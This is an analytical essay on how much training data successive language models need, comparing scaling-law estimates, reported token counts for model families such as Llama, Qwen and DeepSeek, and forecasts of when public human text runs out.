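The exponents imply quite different data requirements for one generation, which is a hundredfold increase in compute. The last column of the table shows what would happen to a model line that starts at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Estimate | Tokens grow as | Tokens | Parameters | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.27 | 3.5× | 29× | 20 → 2.4 |
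| Refitted Chinchilla constants | C^0.49 | 9.4× | 10.6× | 20 → 18 |
| Equal growth | C^0.50 | 10× | 10× | 20 → 20 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | C^0.53 | 11.5× | 8.7× | 20 → 26 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, third method | C^0.54 | 12× | 8.3× | 20 → 29 |

Data grows much more slowly than compute in every row. In every row except Kaplan's, the estimate is between about 9 and 12 times the data, and data grows roughly in proportion to model size.

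*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* applies Hoffmann's second method to compute budgets of up to 10²² operations, then extrapolates to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations Meta planned to use. For that budget, it recommends a compute-optimal model with 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. That is 41 tokens per parameter, twice the usual rule of thumb. An exponent only slightly above 0.5 can make a big difference over such a long extrapolation. At 0.53, the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters grows by a factor of about 1.6 between Meta's largest test budget and its final one.

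The exponent of 0.53 is approximate. With Meta's published constants, the formula gives about 10.5 trillion tokens, but Meta reports 16.55 trillion, which requires an exponent of about 0.538. With that exponent, each generation would need 11.9 times as much data as the last, instead of 11.5.

A developer who can't get ten times as much text can still build a good model. Suppose Model A's developer has a hundred times the compute but only five times the data, and makes the model twenty times larger. By the refitted formula, the larger model's loss would be about 0.004 above the lowest possible for that compute, and about 15% more compute would make up the difference. The gap is small because loss changes very little with model size near the optimum. Meta found that it changes even less as compute budgets grow, and so was comfortable choosing 405 billion parameters instead of 402 billion.

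But using too little data wastes more compute if a developer repeats the mistake. A developer who started from Model A and followed Kaplan's exponent would need about 1.4 times the optimal compute after one generation and 3.8 times after two. Missing the compute-optimal amount of data therefore matters much less for a single model than over several generations.

### What moves the ratio

Lovelace and colleagues note that the best ratio of tokens to parameters varies with the dataset and the training set-up, so twenty tokens per parameter isn't a fixed rule.

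Better data could change the ratio of tokens to parameters by lowering B or raising β. In the earlier example, where selection makes each token worth three ordinary ones, B falls. Under the refitted formula, the optimal model is about 75% larger and trains on 43% fewer tokens, or 6 or 7 tokens per parameter. The next generation would still need about nine times as much data as this one. If better data raised β instead, data needs would also grow more slowly from then on.

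Only *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports the second effect. It found that the optimal split depended on the dataset, and that cleaner text favoured spending more of the compute on model size. Its result for a dataset called OpenWebText2 implies that tokens should grow as about C^0.42, or sevenfold per generation. But Porian and colleagues studied the same dataset and got an exponent of 0.48, close to the 0.50 they found on ordinary web pages. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, since the dataset is small. It is therefore still doubtful that better text slows the growth in data needs, as opposed to lowering the starting point.

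The network's architecture may matter more. Porian and colleagues cite work by Bachmann and colleagues on multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than the transformers behind language models. In that work, which did not involve language, the optimal model size grew as only C^0.35, so the data grew as C^0.65, or twentyfold per generation. The team behind MiniCPM, a family of small transformers, found that its models needed more tokens per parameter than Hoffmann's and credited improvements in model design. Porian and colleagues used most of the same improvements but did not see the effect.

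### Sparse models

Most of the experiments above used dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. A sparse model, or mixture of experts, contains many alternative blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. Only the parameters active for each token count toward training compute, so C ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens. The inactive parameters add almost no training compute but still give the model more room to store what it learns.

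The formula for dense models puts limits on how much data a model with more total parameters than active ones should be trained on. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has about 18 times as many total parameters as active ones.

If the inactive parameters were useless, the model would behave like a small dense one and need about 20 tokens per active parameter. If they were as useful as the active ones, it would behave like a dense model of its full size that took an eighteenth of the usual compute to train. It would then need about 20 tokens per total parameter, or 360 per active parameter. Because optimal data grows as the square root of compute, it would need √18, or about 4.2, times as many tokens as a dense model trained with the same compute.

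The right figure must be somewhere in between, because inactive parameters help, but presumably less than active ones. DeepSeek-V3, with 22 tokens per total parameter and 400 per active parameter, is at the very top of the range. It was probably trained on more tokens than would minimize loss for its compute.

The optimum is harder to measure here because researchers have to vary the number of experts as well as model size and the amount of data. In an early attempt in 2022, Clark and colleagues found that extra experts helped less as models grew. But Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the study trained every model on the same number of tokens, which may have understated the benefit of extra experts.

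Sparsity affects the growth of data needs only when it changes between generations. If compute rises a hundredfold and sparsity stays the same, the new model needs about ten times as much data as the previous one. If the developer also switches from a dense model to one with 18 total parameters for each active one, the new model could need up to 42 times as much.

### Why developers train past the optimum

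The compute-optimal split gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only in this sense. This ratio ignores the cost of using the model afterwards, which for a popular model can exceed the cost of training it.

Processing a token takes about 2N operations, so a smaller model costs less each time someone uses it. It also needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. A developer can make a smaller model as good as a larger one by training it on more tokens than the compute-optimal number, which is called overtraining. The extra text doesn't make the model worse, but training it costs more than training a larger model to the same loss.

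Model B is a mild case of training a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal. Under the refitted formula, the optimum for its training compute is 105 billion parameters and 1.9 trillion tokens. Model B has 50 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, and its loss is only 0.005 higher than the optimum. A compute-optimal model with 95 billion parameters could have matched that loss with 18% less training compute, but would take almost twice as many operations per token to run. Model B therefore uses less total compute once it has processed about 2.3 trillion tokens for users, or a little over a billion requests of 2,000 tokens each.

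In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) added this kind of running cost to the scaling law. They concluded that developers who expect about a billion requests should train smaller models on more data than in the Chinchilla split. In their calculation, the right amount of overtraining depends on the demand a developer expects.

Some developers go much further than Model B's. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) gives the example of the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, while the Chinchilla law would suggest about 200 billion tokens. By the refitted formula, a 34-billion-parameter model could have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute. But it would need about four times as much compute to run, so after about 11 trillion tokens of use, the smaller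 model would have used less compute in total.

Those last figures are rough, because they come from applying the formula at almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, far above the ratios in most scaling experiments. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that the models kept improving even at the highest ratios, but that scaling laws fitted only at typical ratios overestimated the benefit of the additional tokens. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that the three-term formula, when fitted only to runs that all had the same number of tokens per parameter, explained an average of 78% of the variation in loss at other ratios, while Kaplan's formula explained only 50%. Training a heavily overtrained model therefore probably takes more compute than the formula suggests.

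Overtraining raises the amount of data a model uses, but it doesn't necessarily change how fast that amount grows. If every generation had 80 tokens per parameter instead of 20, each model would use twice as much data as a compute-optimal one with the same compute, and the next generation would still need about ten times as much. Data grows faster only when developers overtrain each generation more than the last, as happened between Model A and Model B. Data grew twentyfold, roughly tenfold from following the compute-optimal split and another twofold because the developer wanted Model B to be cheaper to run. If text ran short, the developer could give up that doubling with almost no effect on loss, but would have to run a model twice the size.

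## How much data successive models were trained on

A developer who follows the compute-optimal split uses about ten times as much data for a hundred times the compute. Many developers have used far more data than that. Between November 2023 and September 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba released successive versions of its 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on 3 trillion, 7 trillion and 18 trillion tokens. The model's size stayed the same, so all of the extra compute went into data.

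The table below follows Qwen and several other model families. Most of its figures come from Epoch AI, whose table of language models and their datasets runs to August 2025. Epoch uses developers' own numbers where it can, but papers often don't report dataset size plainly, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. The token counts for Llama 3.1, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 come from the developers. The sources for the last two are *Kimi K2* (2025), by the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Compute for the two DeepSeek-V4 models is calculated as 6 × active parameters × tokens. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is total parameters and the second is active parameters.

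| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 1.5B | 11B | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 7 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175B | 370B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2 |
| GPT-4 (unconfirmed) | Mar 2023 | undisclosed | 4.9T | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | unknown |
| Llama 1 | Feb 2023 | 65B | 1.3T | 5.5 × 10²³ | 20 |
| Llama 2 | Jul 2023 | 70B | 2T | 8.1 × 10²³ | 29 |
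| Llama 3.1 | Jul 2024 | 405B | 15.6T | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 39 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | Apr 2025 | about 2T / 288B | 30T | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 15 / 104 |
| Qwen | Nov 2023 | 72B | 3T | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 42 |
| Qwen2 | Jun 2024 | 72B | 7T | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 97 |
| Qwen2.5 | Sep 2024 | 72B | 18T | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 250 |
| Qwen3 | Apr 2025 | 235B / 22B | 36T | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 153 / 1,640 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 671B / 37B | 15T | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 22 / 400 |
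| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Apr 2026 | 284B / 13B | 32T | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 113 / 2,460 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 1.6T / 49B | 33T | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 21 / 670 |
| GLM-130B | Aug 2022 | 130B | 400B | 3.5 × 10²³ | 3 |
| GLM-4.5 | Aug 2025 | 355B / 32B | 23T | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 65 / 720 |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 1T / 32B | 15.5T | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 16 / 480 |

The GPT-4 figures are outside estimates. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute and dataset make-up from its technical report. Some records in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* rely on partial information or leaks, and Epoch AI grades them by confidence. The most reliable records are accurate to within a factor of 3, and the most speculative to within a factor of 30. Even if the GPT-4 record were among the most reliable, the dataset could contain anywhere from 1.6 trillion to 15 trillion tokens.

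For most other closed models, there is no estimate of dataset size at all. Epoch AI's table gives none for Anthropic's Claude models, Google's Gemini models or xAI's Grok 4, though Epoch AI calls Grok 4's training run the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Some developers disclose only that they used "trillions" of data points. So the public record of training data mostly covers open models, which are no longer the largest.

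### Growth from one release to the next

Dividing each model's figures by those of its predecessor gives the growth per release:

| Step | Months between | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 15 | 34× | 163× |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 (unconfirmed) | 34 | 13× | 68× |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | 5 | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 | 12 | 7.8× | 47× |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 Behemoth | 8 | 1.9× | 1.4× |
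| Qwen to Qwen2 | 6 | 2.3× | 2.3× |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 3 | 2.6× | 2.6× |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 7 | 2× | 0.6× |
| DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro | 16 | 2.2× | 2.9× |
| GLM-130B to GLM-4.5 | 36 | 58× | 13× |

Training data doesn't grow by a typical multiple with each release, because version numbers are a poor guide to compute. It is fairer to compare across the whole Llama family. From Llama 1 to Llama 4 Behemoth, data grew 23-fold while compute grew about 95-fold, close to the hundredfold increase that makes one generation. For the GPT models, scaled to exactly a hundredfold increase in compute, the growth in data was about 24-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 17-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Data in these families therefore grew roughly twice as much as the compute-optimal split would suggest.

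In the Qwen and GLM families, data grew faster than compute, partly because their developers switched to sparse models. Qwen3 has only 22 billion active parameters where Qwen2.5 had 72 billion, so Alibaba could process twice as many tokens with about 60% of the compute. The GLM family also started from a very low base. Zhipu AI trained GLM-130B on only about 3 tokens per parameter, which was normal before the Chinchilla results persuaded developers to use more.

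Within a single release, the token count hardly depends on model size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has almost four times as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, yet DeepSeek trained it on only 3% more tokens. Its report describes one pretraining corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens for both. Once a developer has built a corpus, it is natural to train every model in the series on it, which makes the smaller ones heavily overtrained. The token count in a model's description therefore reflects how much text the developer had prepared more than how much that model needed.

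### Have token counts levelled off?

The largest counts in the table rose from about 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to 36 trillion with Qwen3 in April 2025. A year later, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion, more than double DeepSeek's earlier count but still below Qwen3's.

Other recent models were trained on less data. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, fewer than Meta used two years earlier. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both from the summer of 2025, were trained on 15.5 trillion and 23 trillion tokens.

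The record among these open models did not rise between April 2025 and April 2026, a clear slowdown from the earlier pace. If training data had grown at Epoch's long-run rate for language datasets, 3.7 times a year, the 15 trillion tokens used for the first Llama 3 models in April 2024 would have become 205 trillion by April 2026, about six times what DeepSeek used. But this comparison covers only one year and a handful of models, and a single release from any developer could change this conclusion.

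Epoch's table lists gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150 trillion training tokens. That is more than four times the figure for Qwen3 and more than six times the 23 trillion listed for gpt-oss-20b, which came out on the same day. Epoch probably calculated the figure from its estimate of the model's compute, because C ≈ 6ND gives almost exactly 150 trillion tokens for that estimate and the model's roughly 5 billion active parameters. If so, the figure is not independent evidence of a huge dataset, and any error in the compute estimate causes a proportional error in the token count.

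Models can keep improving even when the token count stays flat. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter successor to Kimi K2, with 104 billion parameters active. Its developers estimate that changes to the architecture, along with better training and data recipes, made scaling about 2.5 times more efficient overall. Matching K2's ratio of tokens to active parameters would have taken about 50 trillion tokens, but efficiency gains like these suggest that a developer could do well with fewer.

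### Epoch's two growth rates

People who say that AI's appetite for data is growing exponentially often rely on two numbers from Epoch AI. The size of language datasets grows 3.7 times a year, and the compute used for frontier language models grows 5 times a year. If both are right, the power that links data to compute is the x for which 5ˣ = 3.7:

x = ln 3.7 / ln 5 ≈ 0.81

Data would then grow as roughly C^0.8, which means about 40 times as much data per generation instead of the compute-optimal ten.

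However, Epoch measured the two rates on different models over different years. Epoch's list for the dataset trend covers language models published between September 2010 and August 2025, including translation systems, small academic networks and models that also process images. The entries for 2016 range from 200,000 data points, for a program that picks out names in text, to 390 billion, for Google's translation system. The larger figure is slightly more than Epoch gives for GPT-3.

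The confidence interval for compute growth is much narrower. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that compute has grown 4 to 6 times a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval) among models that ranked in the top five by compute. That range alone allows any exponent between 0.73 and 0.94. An Epoch AI analysis that ran to May 2024 also found growth of about 5 times a year among the ten largest language models after mid-2020, with a wider interval of 3.1 to 7.3.

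Pairing the dataset trend with other compute trends gives quite different answers:

| Epoch's compute trend | Models and period | Implied exponent | Data per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5× a year | Notable language models, June 2017 to May 2024 | 0.58 | 15× |
| 5× a year | Frontier language models, since 2020 | 0.81 | 42× |
| 4.4× a year | Notable AI models of all kinds, since 2010 | 0.88 | 58× |
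| 4.2× a year | Frontier models, since 2018 | 0.91 | 67× |

None of these pairs matches properly. The 9.5-fold rate is for language models, but it covers only seven of the fifteen years. Epoch thinks it was so high because language models began small and were catching up with the rest of AI until about 2020. The 4.4-fold rate covers nearly the right years, but it includes systems unrelated to language.

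### Testing the relation on the same models

A cleaner test uses the models for which Epoch lists both data and compute. Starting with GPT-3, eight models in its table set a new record for compute when they appeared: GPT-3, Jurassic-1-Jumbo, Megatron-Turing NLG, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, PaLM, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Behemoth. On a chart of data against compute with logarithmic axes, the best-fit line through these models has a slope of 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. This slope is the exponent. Leaving out GPT-4, whose figures are unconfirmed, raises it to 0.93. Starting a year earlier, with Facebook's RoBERTa in July 2019, adds four models and lowers it to 0.73.

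So C^0.8 survives as a rough description of the past, even though the two rates behind it don't belong together. It doesn't survive as a rule, because the same eight models followed two very different patterns:

- From GPT-3 in 2020 to Google's PaLM in April 2022, compute grew 8-fold and data only 1.6-fold, an exponent of about 0.2.
- From PaLM to Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, compute grew 21-fold and data 52-fold, an exponent of about 1.3.

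The early figure is close to the 0.27 that Kaplan and colleagues recommended, and the later one reflects a correction. After Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the largest models had been trained on too little data, developers had to make up the shortfall in addition to the normal growth in data. They also overtrained their models more and switched to sparse models.

Developers can only correct a given shortfall once. This correction also relied on models getting smaller, from 540 billion active parameters in PaLM to 288 billion in Llama 4 Behemoth. I would therefore treat 0.8 as the average of a period of neglect and a period of catching up, not as a forecast for the next generation.

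Training compute for the eight models also grew more slowly than Epoch's headline rate, as did their data. Between GPT-3 and Llama 4 Behemoth, compute grew about 2.9 times a year and data about 2.5 times. Compute growth is lower largely because the eight models exclude the biggest recent runs, which have no published dataset size. Grok 4, for example, used roughly ten times as much compute as Llama 4 Behemoth, by Epoch's estimates, but xAI has not published the number of training tokens.

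Extending the relation to those runs gives an implausible result. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of top-five models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. If data had scaled as C^0.8, it would have grown about 1,600-fold, from GPT-3's 370 billion tokens to nearly 600 trillion. That is about twice the stock of public human text given in Epoch's *Machine Learning Trends*. A closed developer could in principle reach that total with repeated or machine-written text, but data more likely stopped keeping pace with compute.

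Post-training would help explain that. Epoch AI counts both pretraining and fine-tuning in a model's training compute, but the token counts above cover only pretraining. As developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, total compute can rise steeply without any more text. The exponent would then fall even if pretraining's data requirements had not changed.

### What a larger token count can hide

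Even an accurate token count doesn't show how much new human text a developer found, partly because the count may include repeated text. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, which republishes Epoch's numbers, counts only unique examples, while developers more often report all the tokens they processed, including repeats.

Epoch's compute estimate and GPT-2's size imply that OpenAI trained the model on about 210 billion tokens, or around 19 passes over a dataset of 11 billion. The same calculation for GPT-3 gives about 300 billion tokens, less than one pass over its 370-billion-token dataset. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, unique text therefore grew 34-fold, while tokens processed grew only about 1.4-fold. The number of passes for GPT-2 and the growth in tokens processed are approximate because they depend on a rough estimate of GPT-2's compute.

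The figures for Llama 4 have a similar problem. Epoch lists a dataset of 30 trillion tokens for Scout and Maverick, the two smaller models in the series, which each have 17 billion active parameters. But its compute estimates imply that Meta processed about 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. If so, Meta must have repeated some data for Scout and left some out for Maverick. These models also process images, so not all of the tokens were text. Outsiders can rarely check for repetition, because Epoch's database gives the number of passes over the training data for only 22% of its roughly 3,700 models.

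Some of the tokens may also come from other models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in the pretraining data for a family of open models. Such tokens may be as useful as human text, but a total that includes them doesn't show how much human text the developer used, so it isn't directly comparable to a total from web pages alone.

Token counts also depend on how strictly developers filter their data. Epoch estimates that the pages in Common Crawl contain hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, about ten times as many as the largest training datasets, so a developer could multiply its token count by accepting pages it used to reject. Stricter filtering lowers the count. For V4, DeepSeek removed web pages that looked auto-generated or followed a template, so its corpus may have improved by more than the doubling in size suggests.

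Differences between tokenizers also distort the comparison. Motif 3's tokenizer can merge several words into a single token. Its 12.5 trillion training tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers its developers compared. That difference of about a fifth is small compared with the growth from Llama 1 to Llama 4, but it is enough to reverse the order of two models with similar counts, such as Motif 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

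Finally, successive datasets overlap. DeepSeek built V4's corpus on top of V3's, adding more multilingual text, scientific papers, technical reports and other long documents, as well as agentic data (records of models carrying out tasks in several steps, often with tools). The report gives no token count for any of these and, as The Decoder points out, names no datasets or licence sources. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about 18 trillion more tokens than V3, but outsiders can't tell how many of them were human text DeepSeek hadn't used before.

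## How much human text is left

Developers rarely disclose how much of a training set is new human text, but outsiders can estimate how much is available. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues made the best-known estimate for Epoch AI in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and revised it heavily in 2024. In a summary of the revision with the same title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, and expected language models to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

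The 300 trillion tokens are about eight times the 36 trillion in Qwen3's training data. But the 300 trillion includes an allowance for repetition, so the amount of distinct text is much smaller.

### From web pages to usable tokens

The estimate starts with the number of pages in Google's search index. Villalobos and colleagues chose 100 words, from common to rare, and compared how often each appears in a large sample of clean web pages with how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in the sample, and Google finds it on 250 million pages, the index should contain about 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was 250 billion pages, with a 95% range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. At roughly 2,000 tokens a page, the index holds about 510 trillion tokens.

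Much of that text is spam, boilerplate or otherwise poor, so they assumed developers would keep 10% to 40% of it, or 51 trillion to 204 trillion tokens. They multiplied this by 3 to 5 because a model can usefully train on the same text several times. After allowing for the uncertainty at each step, they got a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

The central estimate of 300 trillion therefore amounts to 60 to 100 trillion distinct tokens, each used three to five times. If Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens were all distinct human text, Alibaba would already have used more than a third of the supply. The eightfold increase from there to 300 trillion would come mostly from repeating text rather than finding more.

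New writing adds to the stock slowly. Google's index fluctuated over the previous decade without clearly growing, even though the number of internet users kept rising. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that dead links may cancel out much of the growth, since 2% to 16% of links break each year, or that Google may limit its index to save money. They calculate that paying 10 million people to type for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

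### Two forecasts of demand

To find out when developers would use up the stock, Villalobos and colleagues forecast the size of the largest training sets in two ways. The simpler forecast extends the historical trend, which they put at about 2.4 times a year. The other starts from a projection of training compute and assumes that developers follow the compute-optimal split, with 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 into C ≈ 6ND gives:

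D = √(20C/6)

The two forecasts stay close until about 2030. After that, the compute-based one grows more slowly because it assumes that chips, electricity and money will limit the size of training runs. Villalobos and colleagues gave each forecast equal weight. In the combined forecast, the median year in which a single model uses the whole stock is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Training that model would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations.

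Overtraining would use up the stock sooner. At five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, developers need about 2.2 times as much data, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the stock would run out by 2027. At a hundred times the optimal ratio, developers need ten times as much data, and the stock would have run out by 2025. Only small models, such as the smallest Llama 3, have come near that ratio. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version at only about ten times the optimal ratio.

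The first version of the paper, in 2022, gave a much earlier date because it used a narrower definition of good text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text in digitised books, scientific papers and public code, and assumed these sources make up 30% to 50% of a high-quality dataset. That gave about 9 trillion words, which they expected developers to use up around 2024, while lower-quality text would last until between 2030 and 2050.

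The forecasters raised their estimate of high-quality text because of two findings. Other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. The finding that models can reuse text without much loss raised it by a further factor of two to five. Together, these changes moved the projected date for running out of text four years later, even though nobody had discovered a new supply.

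The definition of usable text could widen again. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. The newer datasets cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations and fairly easy tests, so the result may not hold for large models. Some of the gain also came from collecting more of the web. Still, the result suggests that better filtering and extraction can get a lot more out of the same pages.

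### The forecast against events

Published training sets have grown more slowly than the forecast. Starting from Llama 3's token count, growth of even 2.4 times a year would have led to 86 trillion tokens by April 2026, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion. If growth resumed from 33 trillion at the same rate, a model would use the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens towards the end of 2028. At 3.7 times a year, Epoch AI's current figure for language datasets, a model would reach that level about a year earlier.

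The largest models are closed, and their compute is closer to the forecast. By the formula above, a compute-optimal model with as much training compute as Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, needs 41 trillion tokens, or fewer if some of that compute went into reinforcement learning. Using up the stock would take a training run with a hundred times as much compute. If compute keeps growing at Epoch AI's rate of fivefold a year, developers will reach that scale in mid-2028, close to the original median.

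The forecast does not seem to have changed much in public discussion either. In August 2026, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reported that Epoch expects human text to run out within six years, which matches the far end of the 2024 interval. The article also cites Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who warned of a "data wall" by the end of the decade.

Other prominent figures in AI think the limit has already been reached. In January 2025 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, claimed that AI training had exhausted human knowledge in 2024, according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has argued that AI developers are already at "peak data". Taken literally, Musk's claim is hard to reconcile with the published figures, since the largest documented training set at the end of 2024 was Qwen2.5's 18 trillion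 tokens. He may have meant only the best text, or the text that developers can still get. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* describes publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages for AI, so the accessible supply may be smaller than Google's index suggests.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published a graph that shows pretraining loss still falling. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe it as showing a "remarkable acceleration" over the past year or so. The graph is good evidence that a shortage of text has not stalled pretraining at OpenAI, but weak evidence that human text is plentiful, because loss can also fall when developers build larger models or use machine-written text.

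Some complaints about a lack of data concern its coverage rather than its volume. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in 2026, argues that existing datasets barely represent most economically important skills, as The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* reports. More web pages of the usual kind would not help much. Ho expects AI companies to pay for data on those skills.

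### How long a larger stock would last

If data use grows by a factor of g each year, a stock k times larger postpones the shortage by ln k / ln g years. The table compares growth of 3.7 times a year with 2.24 times a year, the square root of the fivefold annual growth in compute. The last column shows how much more compute a developer would need to train compute-optimally on the larger stock.

| Size of stock | Extra years at 3.7× a year | Extra years at 2.24× a year | Compute needed |
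|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.8 | 1.4 | 9× |
| 10× | 1.8 | 2.9 | 100× |
| 1,000× | 5.3 | 8.6 | 1 million× |
| 1,000,000× | 10.6 | 17.2 | 1 trillion× |

Ten times more text would last only two or three years longer, so uncertainty about the size of the stock has a limited effect. Epoch's 90% interval extends about threefold in each direction, which moves the exhaustion date by 10 to 16 months. Growth in demand matters more, since the date recedes indefinitely if token counts stay where they have been since 2025.

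With a million times more text, data would hardly constrain developers, because they would run out of compute long before they could train on all of it.

### Data in private hands

A common reply to Epoch is that much more data already exists, but most of it is private. *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, puts the text used to train Llama 4 Behemoth at about 180 terabytes and all the data the world has digitised at 180 to 200 zettabytes. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, so the second figure is about a billion times the first, rather than the million times in the title. IFP concludes that AI developers are limited by access to data rather than by its scarcity.

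These two figures measure different things. Llama 4's training set was selected for training, while Villalobos and colleagues point out that totals in zettabytes cover whatever people and machines create, capture or replicate. Ten copies of a video count ten times. IFP's examples of private data include financial transactions and industrial sensor readings, and IFP doesn't estimate how much of the total is text.

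Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text the largest private sources hold. Facebook has about 3 billion users, who write an average of one post and five comments a month, or around 100 trillion tokens over ten years. The researchers scaled up from several platforms by their share of web traffic and got roughly a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion) for all closed platforms. Messaging apps hold about another quadrillion. Adding a high estimate for the public web brings the total to 3 quadrillion tokens before filtering, about a hundred times the training set of Llama 4 Behemoth.

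At IFP's rate of 6 bytes per token, 3 quadrillion tokens would take up 18 petabytes, one ten-millionth of 180 zettabytes. The count leaves out company documents and medical notes, and email could add hundreds of trillions of tokens, but these sources would have to be enormous to close that gap. Most of the 180 zettabytes is presumably video, images, machine readings and copies.

Astronomy and genomics produce several million terabytes of data a year. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, at face value, this is equivalent to a thousand times their estimates for text, images and video. Some of it could be useful, but it is highly repetitive and noisy, and nobody knows how much would help a language model.

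IFP has a better argument about quality. Companies and hospitals depend on their records, so they keep checking them for accuracy, and even a small share of these records could be very valuable for specialised systems. Using them would help fill the gaps in coverage that Ho describes. But the argument doesn't show that private records could supply the tens of trillions of varied tokens that general pretraining uses.

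Access to private text is a serious obstacle. Villalobos and colleagues argue that training on private posts and messages would gravely violate users' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. The data is also split among rival companies, so no single training run is likely to include all of it. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for working with private data, gives the example of health records, which are divided among hospitals, insurers, biobanks and patients. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that even training on all the private posts and messages would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half.

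According to IFP, data owners hold back even when sharing is legal because a buyer receives a copy and can pass it on, so each sale creates a potential competitor. IFP proposes a system that would let owners control which of a model's answers draw on their data and earn money each time one does. It argues that the technical components already exist, but wants the US government to fund a programme to assemble and test them. The proposal might eventually enlarge the supply, but developers can't train on that data today.

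Developers do have ready access to data from their own products. According to OpenMined, people send ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If the average prompt were 50 tokens long, that would be about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than Qwen3's training set. However, many prompts are personal or repeat what other people have asked, so far fewer tokens would be suitable for training. Much of the other private data that OpenMined describes reaches models only when they are in use. For example, ChatGPT can look up a company's documents to answer an employee's question without OpenAI having trained on them.

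### The shortage of Chinese text

Text can be scarce in a particular language even when the global total is large. Stan cites W3Techs, an internet tracker, which put Chinese at 1.3% of web content, compared with 49% for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. If Epoch's 300 trillion tokens followed the same proportions, about 4 trillion would be Chinese and nearly 150 trillion English. These estimates are rough because the language mix of the web is hard to measure. Villalobos and colleagues found estimates of the English share ranging from 20% to 59%.

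The 1.3% figure greatly understates how much people in China write, because much of their writing never reaches the open web. The companies behind WeChat, a messaging app, and Douyin, a video app, don't share their data with outside developers. Chinese government agencies also hold a great deal of data, but in separate stores, according to La Nación's *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos*. The shortage of Chinese text is therefore largely another case of data being held privately.

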